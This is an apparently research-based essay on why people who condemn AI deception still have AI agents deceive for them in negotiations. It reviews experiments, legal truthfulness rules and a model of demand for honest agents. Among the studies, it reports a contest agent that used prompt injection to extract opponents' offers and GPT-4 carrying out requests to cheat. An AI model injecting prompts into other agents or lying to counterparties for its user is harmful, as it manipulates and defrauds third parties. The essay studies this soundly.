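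Instead, Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 score each prompt for warmth and dominance. Neither score measures honesty, since a friendly agent can still invent a rival offer. High warmth may reflect some deception, because its definition includes acting sympathetic and demonstrating empathy. An instruction to do this resembles the tactics inventory's item on giving the impression of caring about the opponent's welfare.

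Warm agents were more successful overall because they reached more deals, although they earned fewer points than colder agents when they reached a deal on a lease or a job. So contestants had good reason to make their agents pleasant but less reason to make them truthful. The satisfaction ratings came from the opposing agents, and an agent that accepts a false claim about another offer may still rate the deal highly.

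One of the two highly successful prompts that Vaccaro and colleagues describe in some detail used prompt injection, which means feeding another language model text that overrides its instructions. The agent got its opponents to reveal what they were prepared to offer, then pushed back whenever they proposed something worse. It was among the best at claiming value for itself but ranked in the bottom 12% for how satisfied its opponents were. The tactic was certainly underhand, but it doesn't clearly count as deception, because it was meant to get a true statement from the opponent, not to create a false belief.

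The other prompt told the agent to analyze the negotiation thoroughly in advance and to hide this analysis from its opponent. This agent earned the most points of any in the lease and job negotiations, and its opponents gave it the second-highest satisfaction ratings in the competition. Hiding one's reasoning is a form of withholding, which people in the inventory studies were much more willing to authorize than misrepresentation. The agent's success suggests that a well-prepared agent can do very well by being discreet, although the published description doesn't rule out that it also lied.

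Vaccaro and colleagues have made the transcripts freely available, so someone could count the false claims in them. But the count would not show who was responsible for those claims. A language model may invent a rival offer because the person it represents asked for one or because bluffing is common in the negotiations it was trained on. To tell which, a researcher would also have to classify the prompts, as Köbis and colleagues did with the written instructions in the die-roll task.

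Even a careful count would be weak evidence about the general public. Many contestants had an interest in negotiation, all of them were competing for prizes, and the targets were programs negotiating over an imaginary chair. People may be more willing to lie to software in a tournament than to a dealer who needs the sale.

A newer experiment has real people on the other side but no instructions to count. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded colored chips in groups of three. Each player valued the colors differently and didn't know the others' values. In each of three games, players could get help from a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. As an Advisor, it suggested a move that the player could change. As a Coach, it commented on a move the player had planned. As a Delegate, it made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it.

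The researchers wrote the model's prompts, so participants couldn't ask an agent to lie. Agents also had no way to state a lie, because players exchanged only offers, such as seven red chips for three green ones. The experiment therefore can't show how many people would have an agent deceive others for them.

The study by Zhu and colleagues is more informative about whether people want to delegate at all. Participants earned the most on average when the Delegate was available, but they preferred the Advisor. Groups with access to the Delegate captured more of the possible gains from trade than unaided groups had in an earlier study, though the difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing several kinds of help (p = 0.10). About half of the advantage went to players who hadn't used the Delegate, because its proposals gave them better trades to accept.

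Most participants in the common-fund game, the later die-roll study and the tax study said they would rather do the task themselves next time. In the common-fund game, participants were less reluctant to delegate if they had been able to set the agent's rules. People who choose to hand over a negotiation in everyday life may therefore differ from the average participant whom a researcher assigns to an agent, and they may also differ in how much deception they would allow.

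The Advisor and the Delegate would make a good test of delegated deception if players could also send messages. Suppose the model proposed telling another player, falsely, that someone else had made a better offer. The player would have to send the lie herself with the Advisor, but would only have to let the model send it with the Delegate. Comparing the two would show how much people's honesty depends on having to approve the message.

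The best available estimate is that 25% to 40% of people ask a language model to be dishonest. It comes from the die-roll study with written instructions, where there was no opponent to deceive. Köbis and colleagues repeated their first experiment, but the same team used much the same task, so the repetition can't show that the increase in cheating extends to bargaining.

It also can't show that the result extends to other countries. The participants in the first die-roll study, the experiments by Mell and colleagues, and the ticket games were all Americans. The negotiation competition had contestants from all over the world, but its main article doesn't report on their honesty. People in places where haggling is routine may differ from people used to fixed prices, both in whether they approve of inventing an offer and in whether they would tell an agent to do it.

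*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists, among problems for future research, whether delegating to AI makes people more or less inclined to cooperate and be honest. Its co-authors include researchers who have worked on opposite sides of this question: Tom Lenaerts on the common-fund experiment and Iyad Rahwan on the die-roll studies.

### When the other side has an agent too

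Newer agents also change who is deceived. The dealer may soon have an agent too, if he doesn't already, and people seem to treat machines less well than humans. In the first ticket experiment, participants offered 7.27 tickets to a human and 6.34 to an agent, even though they knew the agent represented another participant. That drop of 0.93 tickets is slightly larger than the 0.83 tickets people added when they made their offers through an agent. If the two effects simply add up, a buyer and a seller who both use agents would treat each other about as well as two people without agents.

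Honesty may suffer more. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite experiments by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of a human. Dishonest people also preferred to deal with the machine. The machine received the false report rather than making it on someone's behalf, so this result doesn't fall under M or S as the delegation experiments measured them. But it suggests the car buyer might be quicker to order a false claim if she pictured a program reading it.

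She would still be deceiving the dealer, because his agent would pass on the lie or act on it at his expense. De Melo and colleagues suggest reminding people of the human an agent represents so that they treat the agent more fairly. To test whether such a reminder would also make people more honest, a bargaining experiment could show some principals a name and a face before they write their instructions.

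## Why might people condemn deception and still delegate it?

Someone who condemns lying AI and then has an agent lie for her may be a hypocrite, but her behaviour has other possible explanations. The car buyer may find it easier to have an agent lie than to lie herself. When she answered the pollster, she may have given the answer that sounded best, or she may have been picturing an AI lying to her. Or she may expect the dealer to deceive her and think of the invented offer as self-defence.

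More than one of these explanations could be true of the same person. It matters which ones are, because some imply that she meant what she told the pollster and others imply that she didn't.

### Keeping the lie at arm's length

Köbis and colleagues explain their results by arguing that people pass up profitable lies partly because they would have to see themselves as dishonest, or look dishonest to others. Delegation weakens this deterrent if it lets people benefit from a lie without stating it explicitly. One of their examples is an AI writing tool that turned vague guidance from its users into product reviews with specific false claims, so a user who asked for a persuasive review didn't have to make up the claims.

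They cite *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) for this idea. Moral wiggle room is any feature of a situation that lets people act selfishly without seeing themselves as selfish. Dana, Weber and Kuang describe their experiments as showing "an illusory preference for fairness", which suggests that some people who seem to care about fairness mainly want to avoid feeling unfair.

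If people delegate deception because it gives them deniability, they should cheat more when they can ask for it vaguely than when they have to ask bluntly. Some evidence supports this. In the die-roll experiments, about 75% of participants were honest when they gave explicit rules, but only about 15% were when they used the goal dial. In separate follow-up work, described in Köbis's interview with the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, people were less likely to choose a setting called "maximize cheating" than one called "maximize profit".

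People may mind a lie less when someone or something else tells it, even if they can't deny having ordered it. This could explain two results that deniability doesn't. Honesty fell from 95% to 75% when people wrote explicit rules, even though someone who writes a rule to report a 3 as a 6 can't deny ordering a lie. And when people could choose whether to delegate, about half did so whichever interface they had, although anyone looking for an excuse should have been more willing to delegate with the dial than with the rules.

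Experiments with human delegates support this broader version. In *Avoiding lying*, Erat (2013) found that a significant fraction of people had someone else lie for them when they could have lied themselves. Kandul and Kirchkamp (2016), who extended his experiment in *Do I care if others lie?*, put the figure at roughly 30%. When a lie would cost the target more, more people delegated, but people didn't become more truthful. The target never learned who had sent the message, so people can't have delegated to protect their reputation with the target.

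People might also delegate because they dislike making decisions, or because delegating changes the odds of each outcome. Gawn and Innes (2019) designed the experiments in *Lying through others* to control for such motives and still found people more willing to lie through a delegate than directly.

Kandul and Kirchkamp had 204 people in Jena, Germany, play a game in groups of three, with two senders and one receiver. The receiver had to open one of five boxes, and only the senders knew which held the prizes, worth €8 to each sender and €4 to the receiver. In some rounds all the prizes were in the same box. In others, the senders' prizes were in a different box from the receiver's, so the senders could win only if she opened a box without her own prize. Each sender chose a message that named a box as the one holding the receiver's prize, then decided whether to send it or let the other sender's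 message go out instead. The researchers therefore knew what every sender would have said, including those who delegated.

When everyone's interests agreed, 98% of the messages were true and 10% of senders delegated. When interests conflicted, only 21% of the messages were true and 31% of senders delegated. In those rounds, 47% of the senders who had chosen a true message delegated, compared with 27% of those who had chosen a lie. Multiplying the first of these figures by the share of true messages gives

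0.21 × 0.47 ≈ 0.10.

In about one decision in ten, a sender wrote an honest message and then let someone else, who would probably lie, speak in her place. She could still win €8 without lying herself. This is fairly close to what the car buyer does, although nobody asked the senders what they thought of lying.

The difference between the honest senders and the liars is uncertain. It appeared only as the experiment went on, and the confidence interval for how much higher the honest senders' odds of delegating were runs from 1.2 to over 200 times. The liars who delegated took a roughly one-in-five risk of losing the prize because the other sender told the truth, which makes little sense unless they found something unpleasant about lying in person.

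After each round, senders could give some of their winnings to a different receiver. Kandul and Kirchkamp had predicted that people who delegated would feel less guilty and so give less than people who had lied directly. Instead, those who delegated gave more. Either delegating didn't relieve people's guilt, or the people most prone to guilt were the ones who delegated.

### When the delegate won't lie

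*Lie for me* (Ploner, 2022) found little delegated lying. Its 226 participants included principals who could either roll a die in private and report the result or leave both to a delegate. An even number paid the principal more. When both options offered the same payoffs, 106 principals rolled the die themselves, and 78 of them (74%) reported an even number, compared with about half expected from honest reports. Most principals delegated only when the delegate's roll offered them better payoffs.

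The delegates here had much less reason to lie than those in the other experiments, which could explain the different result. Their pay didn't depend on the roll, whereas the second sender in Jena won the same prize as the first. Ploner found that principals correctly expected the delegates to be mostly honest, so they had little reason to delegate in the hope of a lie. Principals also had little need of a go-between, because nobody else could see their die and they could already deny their own lies.

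Wiggle room therefore helps a principal only if the delegate will comply, and in the die-roll task GPT-4 was far more likely than people to carry out requests for full cheating. Someone who would never ask her brother-in-law to invent a rival offer, because he would refuse, may well ask an AI agent to do it, even though her attitude to lying is the same in both cases.

Even if delegating reduces the principal's moral burden, it may not increase the total number of lies. In *The impact of delegation on the frequency of lying*, Feess and von Bieberstein (2024) registered an experiment based on a model in which a false report places the greatest moral burden on the person who makes it. This gives people a reason to delegate, but which of the experiment's three conditions the model predicts will produce the most false reports depends on the values chosen for its parameters.

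### Guilt, blame and not noticing

Avoiding guilt and avoiding blame are different motives, and there is some evidence for each. Erat's senders looked no better to the target for delegating, so they were probably protecting their self-image. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) reports evidence of blame avoidance from a bargaining game in which a player could propose how to split some money or leave the proposal to a third person. A significant number made the proposal themselves and claimed to have delegated it. They knew who had decided, so the claim can only have been meant to influence the other player. Delegating may reduce blame. Kandul and Kirchkamp cite a study by Coffman in which people punished a wrongdoer less for acting through an intermediary, even when the intermediary made no difference to who was responsible.

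Gratch and Fast (2022), in *The power to harm*, review research suggesting that people who act through human agents receive less blame, expect less retribution, and believe they are acting ethically. They argue that AI assistants create the same problem. If they are right that delegating leaves people feeling ethical, someone who condemns deception may delegate it without feeling that she is making an exception to her own rule, because she doesn't think of what she is doing as lying.

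Gratch (2023) writes in *How AI Will Change the Workplace*, a short article for a general audience, that people feel guilty when they take advantage of someone face to face, and that such checks weaken when they interact through an AI assistant. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence about the guilt. Mell and colleagues recorded which tactics people would authorize, but not how people felt about them. Köbis and colleagues asked participants how guilty and responsible they felt, and in the first two studies how much they feared punishment, but found no pattern they could clearly interpret.

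This result is only weak evidence against the moral-cost explanation, because the comparison needed to test that explanation is hard to make. The explanation predicts that people feel less bad about cheating through a machine than about the same cheating done in person. In the first die-roll study, only about eight of the 152 people who reported for themselves cheated (5%), and they were probably less prone to guilt than most. Comparing them with the 85% who cheated through the dial would reveal very little. In the later studies, each participant reported both in person and through delegates, but the published methods mention a question about guilt only for delegating.

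If people delegate deception because they feel bad about lying themselves, the car buyer's answer to the pollster was at least partly sincere, since a person who didn't mind lying would have no reason to use a go-between. But she may care more about not being a liar than about whether the dealer is deceived. Erat's participants were more likely to delegate when the lie did more harm, so the harm evidently bothered them, yet they responded by having someone else tell the lie.

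### Giving the respectable answer

Perhaps the car buyer never objected much to lying and told the pollster otherwise because it sounded better and had no consequences. If this explanation is right, people should give stricter answers when someone they want to impress is listening, and more lenient ones when they are sure that nobody can trace their answers. People who only pretend to object to bluffing should also bluff in person, so the gap between words and conduct should appear whether or not they delegate.

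People care about looking honest. In the experiment reported in *Deceptive Communication*, senders who had private information and a reason to mislead preferred evading the truth to lying directly, especially if they could tell part of the truth. The researchers conclude that the senders wanted neither to deceive others nor to be seen as deceptive. Only the second motive is self-presentation, since the first is an objection to deception itself, even though a partial truth can still mislead.

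The written instructions in the die-roll task offer a more direct comparison, because independent raters saw more requests for partial cheating in them than the people who wrote them reported. The writers may have understated the cheating to look better, or they may have sincerely failed to see a hint of dishonesty in their own words, as Gratch and Fast would expect. The raters may also have been too suspicious, since GPT-4 found partial cheating in only 8% of the instructions, slightly less than the writers did.

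A similar suspicion could apply to research by Mason and colleagues, who concluded that negotiators overestimate how many other people approve of deception. Some participants may instead have understated their own approval, in which case their guesses about other people would be nearer the truth than their answers about themselves.

The main difficulty with this explanation is that many people give unflattering answers. In the die-roll task, people admitted that a quarter of the instructions they wrote asked for cheating. In the negotiation questionnaires, people were quite open about wanting to hide their bottom line, and in the survey of working machines they seemed to find deception fairly permissible. These studies were online, with no interviewer to impress, so people may well give stricter answers on the telephone. But self-presentation can hardly account for most of the gap if people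 admit this much to researchers who are paying them.

If some respondents condemn deception in order to look good, the norm they state is evidence of what they believe other people respect, not of what they privately think.

### Answering a different question

A person can also sincerely condemn deception in a survey and still delegate it because she has a different situation in mind each time. When the pollster asked about AI that lies, the car buyer may have imagined herself as the target or as a bystander. When she instructed her agent, she stood to gain from the deception. If this explains the gap between survey answers and choices, the gap should shrink when the survey describes the same situation as the choice, with the respondent as the principal.

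Someone who condemns deception by AI but has her agent lie to a car dealer may have thought the question was about AI that lies to its own user. In that case, she hasn't contradicted herself, because we don't yet know what she thinks about agents that lie to dealers. Or she may understand the question and want everyone's agent to be honest except her own. A good way to find out is to ask her whether the dealer's agent may invent another buyer who is about to take the car. If she says no and then has her own agent invent a rival offer, she is applying the rule only to other people.

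People seem to apply rules this way to self-driving cars. They want the cars to save the most lives, unless the car is their own. Levine's work on human lies also found that people who tell lies tend to judge them more leniently than people who hear them. But in the survey about working machines, benefiting from the deception made no clear difference to people's judgement. Its participants only imagined the saving, which may not be enough to bias anyone.

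A difference in perspective can't explain the die-roll results. People who reported their own rolls and people who had a machine report for them were in the same position, since both kept the money, yet the second group cheated more. Perspective could explain M − N, the difference between what people delegate and what they approve of, but not M − S, the difference between what they delegate and what they do themselves. Flattering survey answers could also explain M − N but not M − S, because M − S doesn't involve a survey answer.

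### Expecting the other side to lie

Many people assume that car dealers bluff. A buyer who thinks so may see her invented offer as a way to get back to a fair price, and may sincerely tell a pollster that it would be better if nobody bluffed. If people deceive in self-defence, they should do it less when they know the other side is honest or cannot deceive them.

Some evidence from bargaining fits this explanation. Mason and colleagues made people more or less honest by changing what they expected of others. In the last experiment by Mell and colleagues, participants became more willing to deceive after facing a tough opponent than after facing a fair one.

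Mell and colleagues suggest that a bad experience may have this effect by teaching people tactics they didn't know, provoking them to retaliate, or making them pessimistic about how others negotiate. The researchers point out that returning like for like is a highly effective strategy in human negotiation. Only the pessimism explanation is about self-defence. Retaliation against the tough opponent seems an unlikely motive in that experiment because participants were programming an agent to bargain with other people, though they may still have taken their annoyance out on the next person.

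However, people often deceive others who pose no threat to them. The receiver in the Jena experiment could only open a box, yet 79% of the messages sent or proposed to her were lies when the senders had something to gain. Nobody was trying to cheat the participants in the die-roll task, and the Red Cross wasn't trying to cheat the participants who hid part of their income from it. Self-defence may increase deception in bargaining, but people evidently also deceive without that reason.

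When people delegate deception because they believe others deceive, their stated norm is sincere. A concertgoer who stands up because the row in front is standing may still wish that everyone would sit down. Similarly, the car buyer tells the pollster the rule she would like everyone to follow, but she instructs her agent as she does because she believes others don't follow it. If negotiators overestimate how many people approve of deception, as Mason and colleagues found, some of them are defending themselves against a smaller threat than they imagine.

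### Telling the explanations apart

An experiment could separate these explanations by using one lie, such as the invented offer, and changing one feature of the situation at a time. Each participant would say whether the lie is acceptable and instruct an agent that bargains for real money. For each explanation, the table lists a change that should narrow the gap and how it would do so.

| Explanation | Change | Expected result | What the stated norm expresses |
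|---|---|---|---|
| Lower moral cost | The principal has to write out or approve the exact lie | Fewer people order it | A real dislike of lying, or at least of being the liar |
| Self-presentation | Nobody can link the answers to the respondent | More people call it acceptable | What she thinks sounds respectable |
| Perspective | The question makes clear that the respondent would benefit | More people call it acceptable | A sincere view of a different case |
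| Self-defence | The principal knows that the other side can't lie | Fewer people order it | A sincere rule that depends on others keeping it |

Removing the cause of the gap between people's survey answers and their instructions to agents should change the instructions if the cause is moral cost or self-defence, and the answers if it is self-presentation or perspective. An experiment that recorded only the size of the gap couldn't distinguish these cases, because the gap could shrink by the same amount in either.

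Other effects could complicate the results. Participants who think the researchers are watching may write more honest instructions, so anonymity could change their conduct as well as their answers. Telling people that the other side can't lie might make them judge the invented offer more harshly. Having to write out the lie removes deniability, but the agent still tells it for them, so some extra lying through agents would probably remain, as it did with explicit rules. Adding a group that lies or tells the truth without an agent would show how much remains. Another group with human delegates and the same interface would show whether using a machine made any difference.

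The experiment also has to put both questions to the same people, because totals for a population say little about individuals. If a share N of people approve of the lie and a share M order it, the share who condemn it and order it anyway must be

at least max(0, M − N) and at most min(M, 1 − N).

Suppose that 10% approve and 25% order it. Then between 15% and 25% of people are acting against their own stated view.

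Asking the same people both questions can bias their second answer. People who have just condemned a lie may avoid asking an agent to tell it so as not to look inconsistent, and people who have just asked an agent to lie may decide that the lie was acceptable after all. Researchers could vary the order of the questions or leave a week between them.

No study of AI agents seems to have measured both what people think of deception in general and what the same people delegate. Köbis and colleagues had the same participants report in person, through a human and through a machine, but their published methods include no question about whether such cheating is acceptable in general. Mason and colleagues measured negotiators' ethical views and honesty, but those negotiators negotiated for themselves. The Jena experiment recorded senders' own messages and their decisions to delegate, but not what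 they thought was right.

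## Which should count as the public's standard, the stated rule or the delegated choice?

Suppose someone runs the missing study and finds that 30% of people think an agent may invent a rival offer, while 70% have their own agent do it. A developer who tests agents for honesty would still have to decide whether an agent that invents an offer passes. More data wouldn't help, because both figures are correct and the dispute is about which should determine how an agent treats a stranger. Philosophers, economists and lawyers worked out most of the arguments long before AI agents existed.

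### The case for the stated rule

The argument for relying on people's stated judgements has four premises:

1. A standard for AI agents applies to everyone's agent, so it should rest on what people would accept from everyone.
2. Someone who instructs her own agent is deciding only about her own case, and she profits from the lie.
3. Someone who answers a general question has less to gain from either answer, so self-interest distorts her judgement less.
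4. People can sincerely hold a rule that they break.

People who have an agent lie may still sincerely object to lying, just as drivers who speed can still want speed limits. In *A Lie Is a Lie*, the philosopher Charles Sherwood (2021) cites a study of 1,583 students in eight countries. In every culture, people felt bad when they lied, which the researchers took as a sign that everyone recognizes lying as wrong. Yet when students in a business simulation had to declare how much their company's plant could produce, at least 80% in every country gave a false figure. They may have thought of this lie as an exception, but their discomfort suggests that they did object to lying in general.

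The philosopher Sissela Bok explained in *Lying* (1978) why a liar's own judgement is a poor guide. *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life* gives her definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive someone. Liars know their own reasons and tend to think their lies do little harm. The people they deceive usually judge the same lies more harshly, because someone has manipulated their choices without their knowledge. Liars also want everyone else to keep telling them the truth. An instruction to an agent reflects only the liar's view of the lie.

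Bok's remedy is a test of publicity, a test of whether the liar could defend the lie openly. *Test to Determine Whether One Should Lie* adapts it for counsellors and breaks it into steps. Counsellors first ask whether a truthful alternative would do, then weigh the moral arguments for and against the lie, and finally ask how the public would react if it knew. The car buyer's lie may fail at the first step, because she could get a real quote from a second dealer or name a price and refuse to go higher. Her main argument for the lie is that it saves her $1,500, but the dealer can object that it costs him $1,500. She would then have to defend the lie to a public that includes people who sell cars.

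An opinion poll is a crude version of this test. It collects the public's verdict, but respondents don't have to give reasons or imagine themselves as the dealer. Bok's argument therefore supports stated judgements only if the people who make them have considered both sides.

Economists face a related problem when they decide which wants a society should try to satisfy. John Harsanyi, a utilitarian economist, distinguished people's personal preferences from their ethical preferences, which they form by judging impartially, as if they might turn out to be anyone affected. He also argued that social choices should give no weight to antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. *Laundering preferences* (Goodin, 2010) explains that such filtering is attractive because, if only the amount of satisfaction matters, we can't distinguish the benefit a starving person gets from food from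 the benefit he gets from indulging his sadism.

If society may leave out some of what people want, a lie isn't justified just because 70% order it. But the car buyer's preference differs from a sadist's, because she wants a cheaper car and would be just as happy if the dealer lowered his price unprompted. A strict filter on preferences might also remove the stated rule, since wanting other people's agents to be honest is a moral preference about other people's conduct. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) discusses this kind of filtering, called laundering, for political and moral preferences as well as antisocial ones.

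Filtering also gives whoever does it a great deal of power. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) criticizes economists who treat people's inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what they would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. A tester who dismisses the car buyer's instruction as a lapse and treats her survey answer as her true view does much the same. Harsanyi's distinction between personal and ethical preferences is a better basis for the stated rule because it doesn't require calling the instruction a mistake. The buyer really wants the lie told and also thinks agents shouldn't lie, but only the second is a view about everyone's agents.

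Stated judgements are still open to the objection that people give up nothing by making them. Someone can support an honest rule without noticing that it would bind her own agent and cost her money. That is a good reason to ask whether she would accept a rule that covered both her agent and the dealer's, but not to treat what she wants for herself as her view of what everyone may do.

### The case for the delegated choice

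People who favour the delegated choice can argue that stating a rule has few consequences for the speaker, while instructing an agent has real ones. They can add that some activities have their own rules, which participants understand but general questions about honesty don't cover. If conduct is the best evidence of those rules, a tester should base the standard on what people have their agents do.

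Albert Carr's 1968 article in the *Harvard Business Review* made the best-known argument for separate rules in business. Lee's *Albert Carr on Business Ethics* quotes his claim that business has "the impersonal character of a game". Carr thought most business bluffing reflects no worse on the bluffer than bluffing at poker does. *Albert Carr "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"*, a set of teaching notes, separates his moral claims from his descriptive ones. Two of the descriptive claims are that most business people accept such practices and that anyone who refuses to use them is at a serious disadvantage. Even if both are true, they describe what business people accept, and their customers may not agree.

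Lawyers have gone further and written such exceptions down. In *Machiavelli and the Bar*, White (1980) considered how truthful lawyers should have to be under proposed professional rules, the first to deal explicitly with negotiation. White argued that misleading an opponent about one's true settling point is the essence of negotiating, so a rule requiring complete candour would prohibit much of what it was meant to regulate.

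The rule that American lawyers now follow permits some bluffing in negotiation. Kansas Courts' *Rule 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* bars a lawyer representing a client from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to a third person. But the comment attached to the rule exempts certain statements that negotiators, by "generally accepted conventions", don't ordinarily take as statements of material fact, including estimates of price or value and the settlement a party intends to accept. A lawyer can therefore usually say that her client won't pay more than $20,000 when she knows the client would pay $22,000.

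The rule doesn't apply to car buyers or their software, but it is close to an existing standard for delegates who bargain. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* allows posturing about a settlement position but not a specific, verifiable false claim, such as a false cost figure. The invented offer of the same model from a second dealer for $1,500 less would probably break the rule, because it is specific and the first dealer could check it. The courts may be more lenient, since Sherwood reports that they have very rarely found fictitious claims of outside interest to be fraudulent.

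Lawyers don't fully agree on the limits. An American Bar Association ethics opinion, reported in ABA Journal's *Rules of the Game*, gives lawyers some leeway in negotiations but warns that it has limits. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* omits the word "material" and prohibits any knowingly false statement of fact. *A Reminder About Ethics in Negotiations* criticizes the comment for not explaining what the accepted conventions are, where lawyers should look for them, or whether it matters if the two sides follow different ones.

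Negotiators' behaviour is a poor guide to where the line should be. In another simulation that Sherwood describes, 96 business students represented a vehicle manufacturer buying aluminium hoods from a supplier. They knew the hood would be obsolete in three years, which made the contract much less attractive to the supplier. When the supplier asked how long the contract was likely to last, 2% told the truth, 43% concealed it and 55% lied. The lie wasn't about what price either side would accept, so the lawyers' exemption wouldn't cover it. A tester who based the standard on what most of these students did would have to permit the lie.

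A tester can also learn about the special rules of bargaining by asking people, without having to infer them from conduct. In a British study that Sherwood cites, consumers rated how wrong they found fifty kinds of behaviour, six of which were lies. They judged lying about one's finances while negotiating the price of a new car less wrong than four of the other five lies, including falsely complaining to a waiter that the soup is too cold. The questionnaire had only 240 responses, but it shows that people asked about a specific case can make the sort of exception Carr wanted.

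If stated rules count for less because people risk nothing by stating them, it is still unclear which conduct should count instead. Everyone in the die-roll experiments had money at stake, but far fewer people were honest when they set an AI agent's goal with a dial than when they gave it explicit rules or reported the rolls themselves. The standard could be based on the interface that the actual product uses, but then a developer could relax it by replacing a text box with a dial.

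Someone might defend the more lenient figures by arguing that a delegate's first duty is to its principal. Sherwood quotes the lawyer Charles Curtis, who wrote that one function of a lawyer "is to lie for his client". Sherwood replies that an agent acts in the principal's place, so anything that would be wrong for the principal to do is also wrong for the agent to do on her behalf. If he is right, the extra dishonesty that appears when people delegate is a particularly weak candidate for the public's standard, because people wouldn't commit it themselves.

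Principals who expect the other side to lie have a better excuse. The philosopher Thomas Carson holds that people may lie about their negotiating position if the other side is clearly doing the same and is likely to cause harm by it. Sherwood objects that a lie can hardly harm someone who has seen through it, and Carson concedes that his principle seldom justifies lying. It wouldn't justify the invented offer unless the car buyer had good evidence that this dealer was lying to her, not just a general suspicion of car dealers.

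### What driverless cars can and can't teach

Research on driverless cars has found a similar conflict between what people approve of and what they choose. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of Americans about crashes in which a car must sacrifice either its passengers or other people. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

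In a survey of 259 participants, those who imagined riding with a family member still tended to consider it moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its passengers to save more people. But on a scale from 1 to 100, their median likelihood of buying a car that would minimize deaths was 19, compared with 50 for a car that would protect its passengers.

In another survey, 267 people divided 100 points between different ways of programming a car. They did this three times, to rate how moral each was, how comfortable they would be if other cars used it, and how likely they would be to buy a car that used it. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for their own. Participants seem to have sincerely wanted these cars on the road, but they were less willing to buy one.

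Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all followed a rule but each person is tempted to make an exception for herself. If each person buys the car she prefers, the cars on the road will be ones that most people consider worse. A common rule could prevent this, which is a strong argument against treating individual choices as the public's standard.

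But the participants didn't want the government to impose the rule. In the survey on legal enforcement, average agreement with it stayed below 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, even when the sacrifice would save ten lives. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 if the government didn't impose the rule and 21 if it did. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a rule could lead to more deaths overall by delaying the adoption of safer cars. People who say that AI agents shouldn't lie may likewise object if a developer stops their own agents from lying, or switch to agents with fewer limits.

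These were also answers to hypothetical questions about a product almost nobody could buy. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) cautions against drawing early conclusions from such surveys, because they may not adequately reflect the real situation. An advantage of these surveys over the research on AI deception is that the same people gave both their moral judgement and their preferred choice.

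The crash differs from deception in several ways. In the crash, somebody dies whatever the car does, and a passenger who wants to protect her family has a sympathetic reason for making an exception. A car buyer's agent can avoid lying by keeping quiet or naming a price, and the worst the buyer is likely to suffer is paying more for the car. The buyer therefore has a weaker excuse for exempting herself than the passenger does, and people might object less to a rule against lying on her behalf.

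On the other hand, it is less obvious that everyone would gain from such a rule. Sacrificing one person to save ten reduces the number of deaths, but the invented offer mostly transfers money from the dealer to the buyer. Lies do destroy value when they prevent a good deal. In an example from Sherwood, a buyer would pay up to 90% of the list price and a seller would accept 75%, so they could agree on any price in between. But if the seller claims he can't give any discount, the buyer claims she can't go above 70%, and they believe each other, they will see a gap of 30 percentage points and give up.

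People in traffic also switch between being passengers and pedestrians, while most people who buy cars from dealers will never be dealers. So buyers as a group might prefer a rule that lets their own agents lie but requires dealers' agents to be honest. A general rule for AI agents resembles the traffic case more closely than a rule for car buyers does, because most people will deal with other people's agents as well as their own.

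### Letting demand decide

Developers could avoid choosing a standard by offering both honest and dishonest agents and letting users decide. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) present a mathematical model in which demand for the better-behaved agents disappears, even though they bring benefits.

In the model, strangers meet in pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player either cooperates or defects. In the numerical example that Ao and Wu use, both players earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Selfish people care only about these payoffs, so they always defect. The rest are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction worth 3 when both sides cooperate. If a conditional cooperator thinks the other player will cooperate with probability q, cooperating is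 worth 6q to her and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q). She therefore cooperates only if

6q ≥ 5q + (1 − q), or q ≥ 1/2.

Nobody can tell who is selfish. If conditional cooperators make up less than half the population, they all defect for fear of exploitation, and everyone earns 1.

Each person picks an AI agent, and the other person can see which kind it is. A "moral AI" can only cooperate, while an unconstrained agent can cooperate or defect. A conditional cooperator who meets a moral AI knows it will cooperate, so she cooperates too. Selfish people never choose moral AI because it would stop them from defecting. Conditional cooperators start to choose it once they make up more than one sixth of the population.

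If they make up a third of the population, the model's formulas imply that 60% of them, or 20% of the whole population, choose moral AI.

| Person | Average earnings |
|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator with moral AI | 1.0 |
| Conditional cooperator with an unconstrained agent | 1.4 |
| Selfish person | 1.8 |

No group earns less than it would without moral AI, but selfish people gain the most because they can exploit agents that always cooperate. Ao and Wu assume that the preferences of higher earners spread through the population. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls to one sixth, at which point nobody chooses moral AI any more.

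In Ao and Wu's model, demand for moral AI falls from 20% to nothing because people earn more by exploiting others. Nobody changes her mind about what is right, but a tester who watched only the market might conclude that the public had stopped caring about good behaviour. If everyone had to use moral AI, each person would earn 3, compared with an average of about 1.6 in the example. Ao and Wu don't model such a requirement, but the result follows directly from their payoffs.

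Ao and Wu also consider a moral AI whose safeguards sometimes fail, leaving the user free to defect. Rare failures make the agent more attractive, because others still trust it and its user can occasionally take advantage of them. With a 10% chance of failure, conditional cooperators start using it when they make up 15.5% of the population instead of 16.7%. If honest agents work the same way, users may prefer one that is honest enough for others to believe it but still lies now and then.

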